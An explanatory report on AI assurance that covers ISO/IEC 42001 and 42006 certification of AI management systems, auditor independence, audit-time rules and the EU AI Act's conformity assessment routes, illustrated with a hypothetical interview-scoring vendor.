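# AI assurance standards, certification schemes and auditor training: how they are designed and whom they serve

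## What AI assurance is and who takes part in it

AI assurance is the checking of AI systems, and of the organisations that build or use them, so that other people can rely on the result. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes it as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. Communication distinguishes assurance from ordinary testing, because people outside a developer can't act on test results it keeps to itself. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the British assurance market in 2024 and put their contribution to the economy at about £1.01 billion, although firms that check other companies' systems made up a fairly small part of the market.

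### The basic terms

Most of the vocabulary of AI assurance comes from conformity assessment, the practice of showing that a product, firm or person meets stated requirements. This practice developed around manufactured goods before it was applied to AI. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), through which national standards organisations work together, maintain a common glossary of its terms as a standard, ISO/IEC 17000 (second edition, ISO/IEC 2020).

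A *standard* is a published set of requirements against which someone can check an organisation, a system, a process or a person. An *audit*, as ISO/IEC define it, means gathering relevant information about the thing under examination and judging objectively how far it fulfils the requirements. The requirements must exist before the audit starts so that the auditor knows what information to collect. *Certification* is a third party's formal statement that the thing examined has met the requirements. *Accreditation* is a similar statement that a certification body is competent, impartial and consistent in its work. A company that vouches for its own product makes a *declaration*, which is not certification.

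"Evaluation" is a looser term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for auditing the most advanced AI developers, uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models, systems or the organisations that run them. For example, a developer's engineers carry out an evaluation when they run their model through a set of test questions. An audit can contain many evaluations, but it also needs a qualified examiner, systematic evidence and a conclusion about whether a claim is accurate or a standard is met. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) adds that an effective external audit has to end in a determination, such as a pass or a fail, so that the people who depend on the audit can act.

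Much of what AI researchers call auditing would not qualify. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of the literature on auditing AI systems as integrated wholes, found that most of the audits it covered had no external, independent auditor and that fewer than 5% of the documents cited an established standard or certification. More than 66% of those audits were concepts or proposals, so the figures describe research better than commercial practice. But practitioners also complain that the term is unclear. Patrick Sullivan of the compliance firm A-LIGN, in an interview for Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, called the phrase "AI audit" so loaded that "it's almost impossible to know what we're actually talking about". One client may want a review of its governance, while another may want a test for biased outcomes.

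### One certificate, from the standard to the job applicant

A hypothetical company sells software that scores recorded job interviews. Large employers have started asking it for a certificate of responsible AI, and it decides to get one.

The chain begins with a standard-setter. Technical committees, with members from national standards bodies, agree on requirements, and ISO and IEC publish and sell the text. The vendor chooses ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for an *AI management system*, meaning the policies, roles, risk assessments and reviews an organisation uses to govern its AI. The standard-setter is paid for the document but never meets the vendor.

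Someone also has to set the rules for who or what is eligible, which requirements apply and how they are checked. ISO and IEC call such a set of rules a *scheme*. Its owner can be a government authority, a trade association or a certification body itself.

The vendor then hires a certification body and becomes the *auditee*. It pays a fee and opens its records, hoping to receive a certificate that its sales staff can show to employers. The certification body sends auditors, who are paid for their judgement but depend on the auditee for nearly everything they see. The UK government lists what assurance providers may need: the limits of the system's intended use, its training data and outputs, the algorithm and its parameters, the arrangements for monitoring and updating it, and its governance documents. Some assurance work requires access to the model's inner workings, while some requires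 only documents. Vendors often hold material back because they fear revealing trade secrets or never kept good records.

In the sequence that ISO/IEC set out, after the evidence is gathered, someone reviews whether it is adequate, someone decides whether the auditee has met the requirements, and only then does the body issue its statement. Afterwards the body can repeat the checks at intervals (known as surveillance) and suspend or withdraw the certificate if the auditee no longer meets the requirements.

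An employer still has to decide whether to trust the certification body. Shea Brown, founder of the AI assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients "can't really tell who's legitimate". Accreditation is meant to help them. An accreditation body, which in Britain is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, examines the certification body and, if satisfied, formally recognises it. This recognition distinguishes the certification body from firms that nobody oversees. Accreditation bodies can assess certifiers of AI management systems against ISO/IEC 42006, which sets extra requirements for them (ISO/IEC, 2025).

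The *relying parties*, at the end of the chain, act on the result without having done the check. The employer avoids part of its own investigation. An insurer may take the certificate into account when it sets a premium, and a regulator may treat it as a sign of care. In return, they give the vendor trust or business. The job applicant is in a weaker position than any of them. The software affects whether she gets the job, yet she has no contract with anyone in the chain and may never learn that a certificate exists. As ISO/IEC note, a statement of conformity carries no contractual or other legal guarantee by itself, so the certificate alone gives none of these people a promise they could enforce.

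### Four things to check

The vendor's certificate covers its management processes. The auditors checked whether the company has a working procedure for finding and handling bias in its products, but they may never have measured the bias of the interview software itself.

To check whether interview software scores candidates from different groups fairly, someone has to test the system itself, for example by running it on a set of interviews and comparing the scores of equally good candidates from each group. A certificate for the system would cover the software that assesses the applicant, but it would go out of date faster because the vendor can change the software at any time.

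A test can be good or bad, so a third party might certify the *assurance process*, such as the procedure an auditing firm uses to measure bias. Two firms that follow the same certified procedure should get comparable results. Whoever carries out the procedure must be competent, so a professional body might certify the *person* after an examination or a review of their experience.

None of these certificates can replace another. For example, a conscientious company can still sell software that gives lower scores to people who stammer, and a well-qualified auditor can still apply a poor test. An employer who sees "certified" on the vendor's website therefore has to ask which of the four certificates the word refers to.

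The UK government considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance: certifying the individuals who do it, certifying their processes, and accrediting their firms. It did not consider certifying AI products, and it decided to start with individuals. It was wary of certifying processes because providers combine their methods differently for every client, and because best practice is still forming, so a certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. It also thought that providers would find it harder to change a method once it was certified. Certifying individuals, however, depends on training courses and qualifications that the field mostly lacks.

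### Who counts as a third party

The vendor's certification body is an outside firm, but the vendor hired and pays it. Definitions differ on whether this makes it a "third party."

ISO/IEC classify checks by the checker's interests. A first-party check is done by the provider or by a consultant under the provider's control. A second-party check is done by someone with a user's interest in what is being checked, such as a possible buyer, a consumer group or a regulator acting for consumers. A third-party check is done by someone who is independent of the provider and has no user's interest. The definition doesn't mention who pays, and it includes a note not to confuse "first", "second" and "third" with the parties to a contract. By this definition, the vendor's certifier is a third party, and ISO/IEC 42006 classifies all such certifiers that way.

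Researchers who study AI audits tend to classify auditors by whether they have a contract with the audited organisation. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini call auditors with such a contract second parties and those without one third parties. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) calls outside auditors "external" if the audited organisation hired them and "third-party" if it did not.

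In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) define an audit as an independent assessment that measures an identified target against stated expectations, with the explicit or implicit aim of accountability. "Independent" excludes the engineers who built the system, though a separate team in the same company can qualify. "Identified" excludes studies of algorithms in the abstract. The expectations can be a legal threshold or a moral principle and need not come from a published standard, so a newspaper investigation can count as an audit. The aim of accountability, which is absent from the ISO/IEC definition, excludes measurement for its own sake. Birhane and colleagues call auditors "internal" if they have a contractual relationship with the target and "external" if they don't. They would therefore class a vendor's certifier as an internal auditor, although the industry calls it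 a third party.

| Vocabulary | The vendor's own audit team | A certification body the vendor hires | A journalist with no contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | First-party | Third-party | Third-party, if without a user's interest |
| Costanza-Chock and colleagues | First-party | Second-party | Third-party |
| *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* | Internal | External | Third-party |
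| Birhane and colleagues | Internal | Internal | External |

The "third-party" label matters to companies' reputations. Pymetrics, a real company in the same business as the invented vendor, hired outside academics to examine its code and advertised the result as a "third-party audit". Costanza-Chock and colleagues recount that many researchers objected in an open letter because the company had funded the study and several of its employees were co-authors. Having employees as co-authors would also be hard to reconcile with the ISO/IEC definition, though company funding alone would not be.

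The terms *commissioned* and *uncommissioned* avoid this confusion because they depend only on whether an outside auditor has a contract with the company being audited. A commissioned audit is done under such a contract, and the company usually chooses and pays the auditor. An uncommissioned audit is done without one, for instance by a journalist, an academic or a campaign group. Neither term implies that the auditor is honest or competent.

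Whether auditors have a contract with the company affects what they can see and publish. Sasha Costanza-Chock said in an interview for Marketplace's *Algorithms can be biased. Could auditors lend a hand?* that contracted auditors almost always sign non-disclosure agreements, while auditors without a contract publish their findings but have the least access to the system. Birhane and colleagues add that uncommissioned auditors also risk retaliation from the company and attacks on their methods.

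### Two purposes

Financial auditors began by checking past transactions against a baseline. Since the 1980s, according to *Auditing of AI* (2024), people have also expected them to spot business risks and advise management on improvements. Both roles have carried over to AI audits.

One purpose of AI assurance is to benefit the client. According to Brundage and colleagues, a developer can use it to find problems before they become costly incidents, win the trust of business and government customers, have evidence to show in court and stand out when buyers compare bids. The other purpose is to hold the company accountable to people outside it by detecting faults, forcing their correction and informing the public.

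Often one finding serves both the vendor and the applicants. If the auditors discover before launch that the interview software gives lower scores to people with a regional accent, the vendor can retrain it, avoiding a lawsuit and giving the applicants fairer scores. Similarly, Brundage and colleagues report that government testers in Britain and the United States found safety problems in AI models, and the developers dealt with these problems before release.

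If the auditors find the same fault a year after launch, the vendor still wants to fix it, but quietly. Applicants whom employers rejected during that year would want to know, but a non-disclosure agreement prevents the auditors from telling them. The vendor and the applicants also want different things from the audit's scope. The vendor needs a certificate that employers will accept, and the narrowest audit that satisfies them is the cheapest. An applicant might want the audit to check whether interview scores predict job performance at all, and a bad result could force the vendor to withdraw the product. Only the employers are paying customers, and *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) warns that internal audits tend to put the concerns of regulators and customers first, mainly to reduce liability.

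HireVue, a real vendor of candidate-screening tools, shows several of these features. It commissioned an audit from the consultancy ORCAA and, according to Birhane and colleagues, defined the scope itself. Critics accused it of misrepresenting the results and of restricting access to the report with a non-disclosure agreement. HireVue later announced changes, including an end to facial analysis, but only after a campaign group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, had complained to the US Federal Trade Commission. The order of events does not prove that the complaint caused the changes, but it makes it hard to credit the audit alone.

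Brundage and colleagues doubt that one kind of audit can serve every purpose equally well. They argue that a check can be light if it helps a buyer reach a private decision, but needs far more rigour if it has to support a credible commitment between parties with little trust in each other. Publishing audit reports might bring the client's interest closer to everyone else's. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026), which reports early testing of a prototype assurance framework, found that companies currently lack incentives to go through the process. It recommends research into whether regular public disclosure of the reports would put reputational and market pressure on them. For the interview vendor, disclosure would reveal the accent problem to applicants and competitors. That prospect might lead the vendor to fix the problem sooner, or to avoid commissioning an audit in the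 first place.

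## Certifying how an organisation manages AI

ISO/IEC 42001, the standard that the hypothetical vendor of interview software chose, dates from 2023. Organisations of any size can apply it if they provide or use AI products or services. The vendor would have to show an auditor how it decides which risks to accept, who in the company is responsible for them and what it does when something goes wrong. Its software would not have to reach any particular level of accuracy or fairness, because the standard sets none.

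### What the standard requires

The Bureau of Indian Standards' *IS/ISO/IEC 42001:2023* (2024) has the same text as the international standard. Its requirements fill seven clauses. Their numbers and headings match those in ISO's standards for managing quality or information security, so a company that already has a management system based on one of those standards can extend it to AI.

The vendor begins with its *context*: what its AI systems are for, which laws and contracts apply, and what its own role is. It builds and sells the software, and may also use other companies' AI in its offices. It then identifies the "interested parties", which include anyone its decisions can affect, such as job applicants. But the vendor decides which of their requirements its management system will address, and it sets the system's boundaries.

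The next clause, *Leadership*, requires top management to adopt an AI policy, provide the resources to carry it out and make someone responsible for reporting on how well the management system works. The policy must include a commitment to meet applicable requirements, such as laws and contracts.

Planning starts with the *risk assessment*. The vendor writes down criteria that separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. It identifies the risks, estimates their likelihood and consequences for itself, individuals and society, and compares the results with its criteria. The method has to give consistent, valid and comparable results when the vendor repeats it. For each risk that needs treatment, the vendor chooses *controls*, which are measures that change the risk. A designated manager approves the plan and accepts whatever risk remains.

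The *AI system impact assessment* covers only consequences for individuals, groups and society, not for the vendor's own business. The vendor must determine what those consequences could be when customers use its software as intended and when they misuse it in foreseeable ways. The guidance suggests considering whether a system affects people's legal position or life opportunities, as interview software does, and taking account of groups with particular needs, such as disabled people and workers. The vendor must document the findings and use them in its risk assessment, but it decides which outsiders may read them.

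Annex A lists 38 reference controls, which cover AI policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for interested parties, the use of AI, and relations with suppliers and customers. One control requires a process for recording where data came from, and another requires a way to report concerns about the organisation's role. The guidance for the latter recommends anonymity or confidentiality and protection from reprisals. A third control requires the vendor to give interested parties a way to report harm, so a rejected applicant should be able to report it.

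An organisation does not have to adopt every control in Annex A. It compares the controls it has chosen with the annex to make sure that it has missed nothing necessary, and it can add its own. It records the outcome in a *Statement of Applicability*, which names the controls it needs and gives reasons for including or excluding each one. A hospital that only buys AI software might exclude several development controls if its risk assessment shows no need for them and no law requires them. The statement is probably the most informative document in the system for an outside reader, because it shows what the organisation has agreed to do.

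The remaining clauses are meant to keep the system working. The vendor must carry out an *internal audit* at planned intervals, checking its practice against both the standard and its own rules. The standard lets the vendor decide how long those intervals are. In the *management review*, top management considers the audit results, the monitoring data and any failures, and decides what to change. When the vendor finds a *nonconformity*, meaning a requirement it has not met, it must correct the problem, look for the cause, check whether the same thing could happen elsewhere and later review whether the remedy worked.

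### How an organisation sets its own test

Control A.6.2.4 shows how much the standard leaves to the organisation. It requires the organisation to define and document measures for verifying and validating an AI system, and to specify criteria for using them. The accompanying guidance mentions test methods, the choice of test data, release criteria and "acceptable error rates", but does not specify what rates are acceptable.

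Suppose the vendor tests its software on recordings of equally good candidates, half of whom stammer. It decides that the two groups' average scores may differ by up to 8 points out of 100, and it meets this criterion with a gap of 7. A competitor sets its limit at 2 points and misses it with a gap of 3. Applicants who stammer would do better with the competitor's software, but an auditor can record a nonconformity against the competitor if it releases the software without dealing with the shortfall.

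An auditor has some grounds for challenging the 8-point limit. The vendor must be able to link the limit to a valid risk assessment that considers harm to individuals, and it has committed to complying with the law. If nobody can explain where the figure came from, or if the impact assessment ignored disabled applicants, the auditor can object. But if the vendor considered the harm, recorded its reasons and had a manager accept the remaining risk, the standard contains no stricter limit for the auditor to apply.

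### From application to stage 2

Two standards govern the audit. ISO/IEC 17021-1, from 2015, applies to certification bodies for management systems of every kind. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements specific to AI, including rules on auditors' competence and impartiality, and IEC gives its publication date as 7 July 2025. BSI, the British standards body, calls AI management certification a new market and tells certifiers that they must now comply with ISO/IEC 42006 to be accredited for it. India's accreditation body, NABCB, assesses certifiers with its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form that goes through both standards clause by clause.

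In its *application*, the vendor states the scope it wants, its sites, its processes, the work it outsources and the name of any consultant who helped build the system. The certification body checks that it is competent to do the job, then accepts the application or declines it with reasons.

The *scope* determines what the certificate covers. The vendor proposes it, but the certification body must ensure that it includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system and that the Statement of Applicability reflects the scope. If the vendor runs its software on another company's computers, for example, its risk assessment must address that dependence even though the other company is outside the scope.

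Before the audit, the certification body also asks whether the vendor will withhold anything as confidential, such as source code, raw data or records of how well its controls work. It then decides whether it can audit the system adequately without that material. If it can't, it must tell the vendor that the audit cannot go ahead until they agree on access. This rule lets the certifier resist secrecy, although the certifier also judges what counts as an adequate audit.

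*Stage 1* is mainly a review of the system's design. The auditors collect the documents that ISO/IEC 42001 requires, study the vendor's policy and risk assessment, and judge whether the vendor is ready for the main audit. They write a report, which the certification body reviews before it decides to continue. According to the certifier LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note*, its visit usually lasts two days and includes a discussion with top management about strategy and expected outcomes. Before stage 2, the vendor can fix problems that the auditors have pointed out.

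In *stage 2* the auditors check whether the vendor follows its own policies, objectives and procedures, which ISO/IEC 42006 makes an explicit objective of the audit. They interview staff, watch people at work and read records. They might pick one release of the interview software and ask for its test plan, the results and the name of the manager who approved the release. They work from samples, and their report must include a disclaimer saying so. ISO/IEC 17021-1 does not list product testing among its methods for gathering information, though it allows auditors to use other methods.

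### How long an audit takes

The number of audit days limits how many releases, records and people the auditors can examine. ISO/IEC 42006 contains the rules for calculating audit time in a binding annex, and a longer annex gives worked examples. The standard costs 159 Swiss francs from IEC, but the audit firm Sensiba has published a table of auditor days that it attributes to the standard. In Sensiba's *Calculating Headcount for ISO/IEC 42001 Audits*, the estimate depends on how many people work on AI and on the organisation's role. A "producer" is responsible for the full life cycle of a product, from design to deployment. The table below gives some of Sensiba's figures.

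| People working on AI | AI producer | AI developer, provider or user | Several roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 5 days | 3.5 days | 6.5 days |
| 16–25 | 7 days | 4.5 days | 9.5 days |
| 46–65 | 10 days | 7 days | 13 days |
| 126–175 | 13 days | 9 days | 17.5 days |

Sensiba counts contractors and converts part-time work into full-time equivalents. Suppose the vendor has 18 engineers and data scientists who work only on AI. Six product and compliance staff spend half their time on it, which adds 3. Twelve people in IT and security spend a quarter of theirs, which adds 3 more, and two half-time contractors add 1. The total is 25, so as a producer the vendor needs 7 auditor days. One more full-time engineer would move it into the next band, which requires 8.5 days.

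NSAI, the Irish standards authority, says it adjusts this base figure by percentages for features such as a regulated sector, complex AI systems, high-risk uses and arrangements with third parties. If the certifier added a hypothetical 20% because the software influences who gets a job, the audit would take 7 × 1.2 = 8.4 auditor days. Two auditors could split the work, though not reduce the total, and finish in a little over four working days, including the time for writing the report. Each nonconformity can add time for the auditors to evaluate the vendor's remedy.

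According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *What to Expect in the ISO 42001 Certification Process*, each later annual check takes one third as long as the initial audit, or 2.8 days for this vendor. The vendor would therefore receive 8.4 + 2.8 + 2.8 = 14 auditor days over the certificate's three-year life, not counting the renewal audit.

Although headcount is a reasonable guide to how many procedures and records an auditor must examine, it is a poor guide to how many people the software can harm. Two vendors with 25 staff each start from 7 audit days even if one scores ten thousand applicants a year and the other ten million, and only the adjustments can give them different audit times. Basing the time on headcount also gives clients a reason to count fewer people, since fewer days usually mean a lower fee. Sensiba warns clients against leaving out support teams and underestimating the role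 of outside suppliers. The main safeguard is the certifier's duty to check the scope, which works best when the certifier knows the business well enough to notice who is missing.

### Nonconformities and the decision

At the end of stage 2, the auditors present their findings in a closing meeting. They must tie every nonconformity to a specific requirement and describe the evidence for it. They may not suggest a cause or a solution, because they would then be advising a company whose work they have to judge. The vendor itself analyses the cause and proposes a remedy.

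The next step depends on how serious the fault is. A *major* nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system can achieve its intended results. If the vendor had never carried out an impact assessment, for example, the auditors would probably treat this as major. The certification body must verify that the vendor has corrected a major fault before granting the certificate. If it can't do so within six months of the last day of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. For a *minor* nonconformity, such as one missing signature among many, it only has to accept the vendor's plan to correct the fault. A newly certified company can therefore have known faults that it hasn't yet corrected.

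The auditors recommend a decision, but other people in the certification body make it. The vendor receives a written audit report. The certification body owns the report but may not share it without the vendor's consent, unless the law or its accreditation arrangements require it to. An employer who sees the certificate cannot tell from it whether the audit found no faults or twelve minor ones.

### Keeping and losing the certificate

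A certificate normally lasts three years. The certification body carries out a *surveillance* audit at least once a calendar year, except in the renewal year, and the first must take place within 12 months of the certification decision. Surveillance doesn't have to cover the whole management system. The auditors look at internal audits, management reviews, complaints, changes and progress on earlier nonconformities, and the Cloud Security Alliance notes that they often check only a sample of the controls. If they find nothing serious, the certification body can maintain the certificate based on the audit team leader's conclusion, without a separate decision.

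Between these visits, the certifier relies largely on what the vendor reports. The vendor must promptly report anything that may affect the management system's ability to meet the standard. ISO/IEC 17021-1 gives changes of ownership, key managers, sites and major processes as examples. It does not list new versions of an AI model, partly because it was written for management systems in general, but the vendor would still have to report a new version that might have such an effect. ISO/IEC 42006 partly addresses this omission by requiring certifiers to adapt their surveillance to the risks of the client's AI systems.

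A rejected applicant who learns of the certificate can complain to the certification body. The certifier must consider whether the complaint reveals a weakness in the management system and refer a valid complaint to the vendor. It may also audit the vendor at short notice or unannounced. The certifier decides with the vendor and the applicant whether to make the outcome public, so the applicant has no right to publish the findings independently.

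*Recertification* happens before the three years end. The auditors assess the whole system again and review its record over that time, but they need to repeat stage 1 only if a lot has changed. The vendor must correct any major nonconformity before the expiry date, or the certificate lapses. The certification body can restore it within six months if the vendor completes the outstanding work. After that, the vendor must go through at least stage 2 again.

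The certifier has to suspend the certificate if the vendor persistently or seriously fails to meet the requirements, or refuses to allow the scheduled audits. The vendor can also ask for a suspension. A suspended certificate is temporarily invalid, usually for no more than six months. If the vendor doesn't solve the problem in the time allowed, the certifier withdraws the certificate or reduces its scope to exclude the part of the business that failed. After a reduction, the vendor can still advertise its certification for the remaining activities, provided it corrects its advertisements.

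### What a certificate covers

A certificate's scope statement matters more to a buyer than the certification logo. For example, the page for the *ISO 42001:2023* certificate held by Salesforce, a business software company, lists three offerings: its AI Platform, Agentforce and Slack AI. A customer who uses a different Salesforce product should not assume the certificate covers it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also holds a certificate, which it announced was available in its online Trust Center. Times of AI's *Anthropic Achieves ISO 42001 for Responsible AI Governance* names the certifier as Schellman Compliance. Anthropic lists the certification in a help article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work and the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. The article refers people with consumer accounts to a separate article. The consumer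 products may still be covered, since one management system can serve everything a company makes. A customer with a consumer account would need to check the scope statement, which determines what the certificate covers.

People outside the company can look some of this up. On request, a certification body must provide a client's name and the standard, scope and status of its certificate, except in rare cases where the client needs secrecy for a reason such as security. Schellman's *ISO Certificate Directory* lets anyone search by company or certificate number, and Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* includes an entry for ISO/IEC 42001. Directories like these are useful for checking one company's claim, but together they don't give a worldwide count of certificates, because each covers only its own clients or members.

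Even if its scope included every Claude model, the certificate would not show that the models are safe. Auditors assess the company against ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no limits on dangerous capabilities or harmful answers. They look at samples of the company's work and need not test a model themselves. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a management system audit is not an audit of legal compliance. The certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services, and the company may not put the certifier's mark on a product or use it in any way that suggests the product has passed. NABCB checks certifiers on these rules, among other points.

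The certifier must act against misleading claims about certification, and surveillance audits include a check on how the client uses its certificate. But a phrase such as "certified for responsible AI" may break no rule and still lead readers to think the auditors assessed the AI itself.

### Should anyone certify the process?

The best reason to certify the process is that a certificate for the software would quickly go out of date. If the vendor releases a new version every month, 36 versions will appear in the three years that a management certificate lasts. Under a working management system, the vendor would test each version before release, and the auditors could check whether it had done so. The introduction to ISO/IEC 42001 mentions a harder case, in which systems keep learning and so change their behaviour during use.

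A process standard can also apply to systems that have little in common. No single error limit would suit interview software, a tumour detector and a sales forecasting program, but all three companies can identify who might suffer from an error and decide how to prevent it. The required routines may also uncover harms that a fixed test would miss. For example, a complaint from an applicant might reveal that interview software penalises people who stammer, which a test for regional accents would not. An impact assessment might also reveal this if the people doing it consider disability.

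However, the product can still be harmful, as the vendor's 7-point gap shows. The vendor may repeat the measurement for all 36 versions while applicants who stammer keep losing jobs. The certificate's durability then becomes a weakness, because the certificate also stays valid after an update that makes the software worse, at least until the auditors return and happen to sample that release.

Defenders can answer that this understates what the auditors do. The Bureau of Indian Standards edition of ISO/IEC 42001 defines performance to include the results of using AI systems, and requires the organisation to monitor whether its controls are effective. Under ISO/IEC 42006, auditors must determine whether the organisation has achieved its objectives, so a vendor that promised a 2-point gap and delivered a 7-point gap would have a real problem at its audit.

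This answer is right about the text but doesn't resolve the objection, because auditors judge outcomes by objectives that the company chose. The standard limits that choice through the risk assessment, the impact assessment and the law, which should rule out arbitrary or illegal objectives but don't rule out lenient ones. Companies even have some incentive to set lenient objectives, since modest targets are easier to meet in an audit. How often they do so depends on their conduct and can't be determined from the text of a standard.

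So the certificate is evidence only of whether the company has a working way to notice and deal with problems. This has some value to an employer who expects to use the software for years. An employer who wants to know whether the present version treats applicants fairly needs other documents, above all the vendor's acceptance criteria and latest test results. The certificate identifies the version of the Statement of Applicability it is based on, so the employer at least knows what to ask for. The vendor can refuse, because ISO/IEC 42001 requires it to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate". A large employer can make disclosure a condition of the contract, but an applicant has no such leverage.

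A management certificate can also form part of a check on the product. EVS's *New international standard sets rules for auditing AI management systems* (2025), a notice from the Estonian standards body, says that certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products, processes and services. In the final draft of ISO/IEC 42006, ISO/IEC justified reusing the management certificate as a way to avoid duplicate tests. The product certifier could accept the existing evidence about the vendor's procedures and spend its time on the interview software.

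## Certifying an individual AI system

To certify the interview software itself rather than the vendor's procedures, a product certifier has to decide exactly what to test, starting with the software's *intended use*. Suppose the vendor sells the software for scoring recorded interviews in English for customer-service jobs, and expects a recruiter to listen to the answers before rejecting anyone. A good result for that use gives an employer little evidence about how the software would perform on interviews in Spanish, or in a set-up that automatically rejects everyone who scores below 60.

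The next step is to define the system's *boundary*. The vendor's software sends each recording to a speech recogniser made by another company, passes the transcript to a scoring model and shows the recruiter a number. If the tester gives the scoring model clean transcripts, the test can't reveal that the recogniser garbles the speech of people who stammer. Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) argue in *Closing the AI Trust Gap* that most assurance evaluates a model's outputs, while harm and benefit depend on the whole deployed system, including its users and safeguards. They are proposing a new kind of certification, so they have some reason to stress the faults of existing checks, but their point about boundaries still holds. A wider boundary catches more faults, but it also includes things the vendor doesn't control, such as how carefully recruiters listen.

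The certifier then needs *criteria*, such as equal treatment of people who stammer, and a *threshold* for each. A scheme that sets a threshold but no minimum sample size lets a tester pass software on weak evidence. Suppose the average gap between equally good candidates may not exceed 4 points, and a test on 100 matched pairs finds a gap of 3. If the differences within pairs have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error is 12/√100 = 1.2, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.6 to 5.4. The true gap could easily exceed the threshold. If a test on 900 pairs finds the same gap, the standard error is 0.4 and the interval runs from about 2.2 to 3.8, so the software passes.

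The certifier finally issues a result that names the version, use and conditions it tested, and specifies which later changes void it.

### Two routes through the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires an assessment of the systems it classes as *high-risk*. Some are regulated products, such as lifts or toys, or safety components of those products. Others have uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including biometric identification, education, hiring, credit scoring and policing. The list covers software that evaluates job candidates. The vendor of that software is a *provider*, the Act's term for a company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and an employer that uses it is a *deployer*.

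The Act sets requirements for risk management, data, documentation, record-keeping, instructions for deployers, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy but gives no figure.

A provider can show that it meets these requirements in two main ways. One is *internal control*, in which the provider checks itself. It verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its technical documentation to judge whether the AI system meets the requirements, and confirms that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. It then signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, and registers the system in an EU database. In conformity assessment terms, this is a first-party declaration, although a buyer may mistake the CE mark for an outsider's approval.

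The other way involves a *notified body*, an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products where EU law requires a third party. The provider usually chooses the body and pays it. The body examines the provider's quality management system and the AI system's technical documentation. It can have full access to the training and test data where it needs them, and it must run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It can also demand access to the trained model and its parameters, but only after other reasonable means of checking have proved insufficient. If the system passes, the body issues a certificate and then audits the provider periodically.

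| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
| Biometric system for which such standards are missing or only partly applied | A notified body |
| Other listed uses, such as hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider, by internal control |
| AI in products such as lifts and toys | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, normally a notified body |

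For some biometric systems, such as those that police or immigration authorities use, a public supervisory authority takes the notified body's place.

Under the Act, most listed uses do not require third-party assessment. According to its preamble, legislators chose to start with a narrow requirement because professional certifiers' experience was in product safety, and AI outside products poses different kinds of risk. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can later extend the requirement to other listed uses.

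Interview software can thus go on sale without any outsider reviewing it. Protection for applicants comes mostly afterwards. National authorities can demand the documentation and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover for breaching its obligations. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the system. The public database will include the vendor's declaration that its software is compliant, but not the full technical documentation, so applicants can't judge the tests behind the declaration.

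### Harmonised standards and the delay

Engineers need more than the word "appropriate" to know when a system is good enough, and the EU leaves such details to *harmonised standards*. The Commission asks a recognised European standards organisation to write a standard, reviews it and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, if a provider follows the standard, authorities must presume that its system meets the parts of the law that the standard covers. This is called a *presumption of conformity*. A provider may choose not to follow the standard, but must then prove by other means that it complies with the law.

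The European Commission described how it would review the AI standards in a February 2026 reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It said that requirements should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that tests should be reproducible, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance objectively. If the standards meet these criteria, they will restrict providers far more than ISO/IEC 42001, under which the vendor could choose its own 8-point limit.

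The standards are late. The Commission requested them in May 2023 with a deadline of April 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service last updated in October 2026. The standards organisations missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover.

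Partly because of this delay, the EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The duties for listed uses such as hiring, due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. The vendor therefore has 16 more months to comply, during which applicants go without the protection. Some may never get it for the software that scores them, because the Act exempts most systems already on the market at the starting date unless their design later changes significantly.

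One standard, EN 18286:2026 (formerly the draft prEN 18286), is ready. It covers quality management systems for providers of AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) gives its adoption date as 12 July 2026 and says it takes effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October. BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026) describes it as usable in any sector, with a focus on organisations that supply high-risk systems.

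The vendor's ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives it no legal presumption of conformity with the Act, though it can reuse much of the paperwork. The Commission considered the standard for this purpose and rejected it, finding that the two texts differ fundamentally in what they mean by "risk" and in what their management systems are for. ISO's management standards treat risk broadly, as uncertainty about an organisation's objectives, whereas the Act is concerned with harm to health, safety and fundamental rights.

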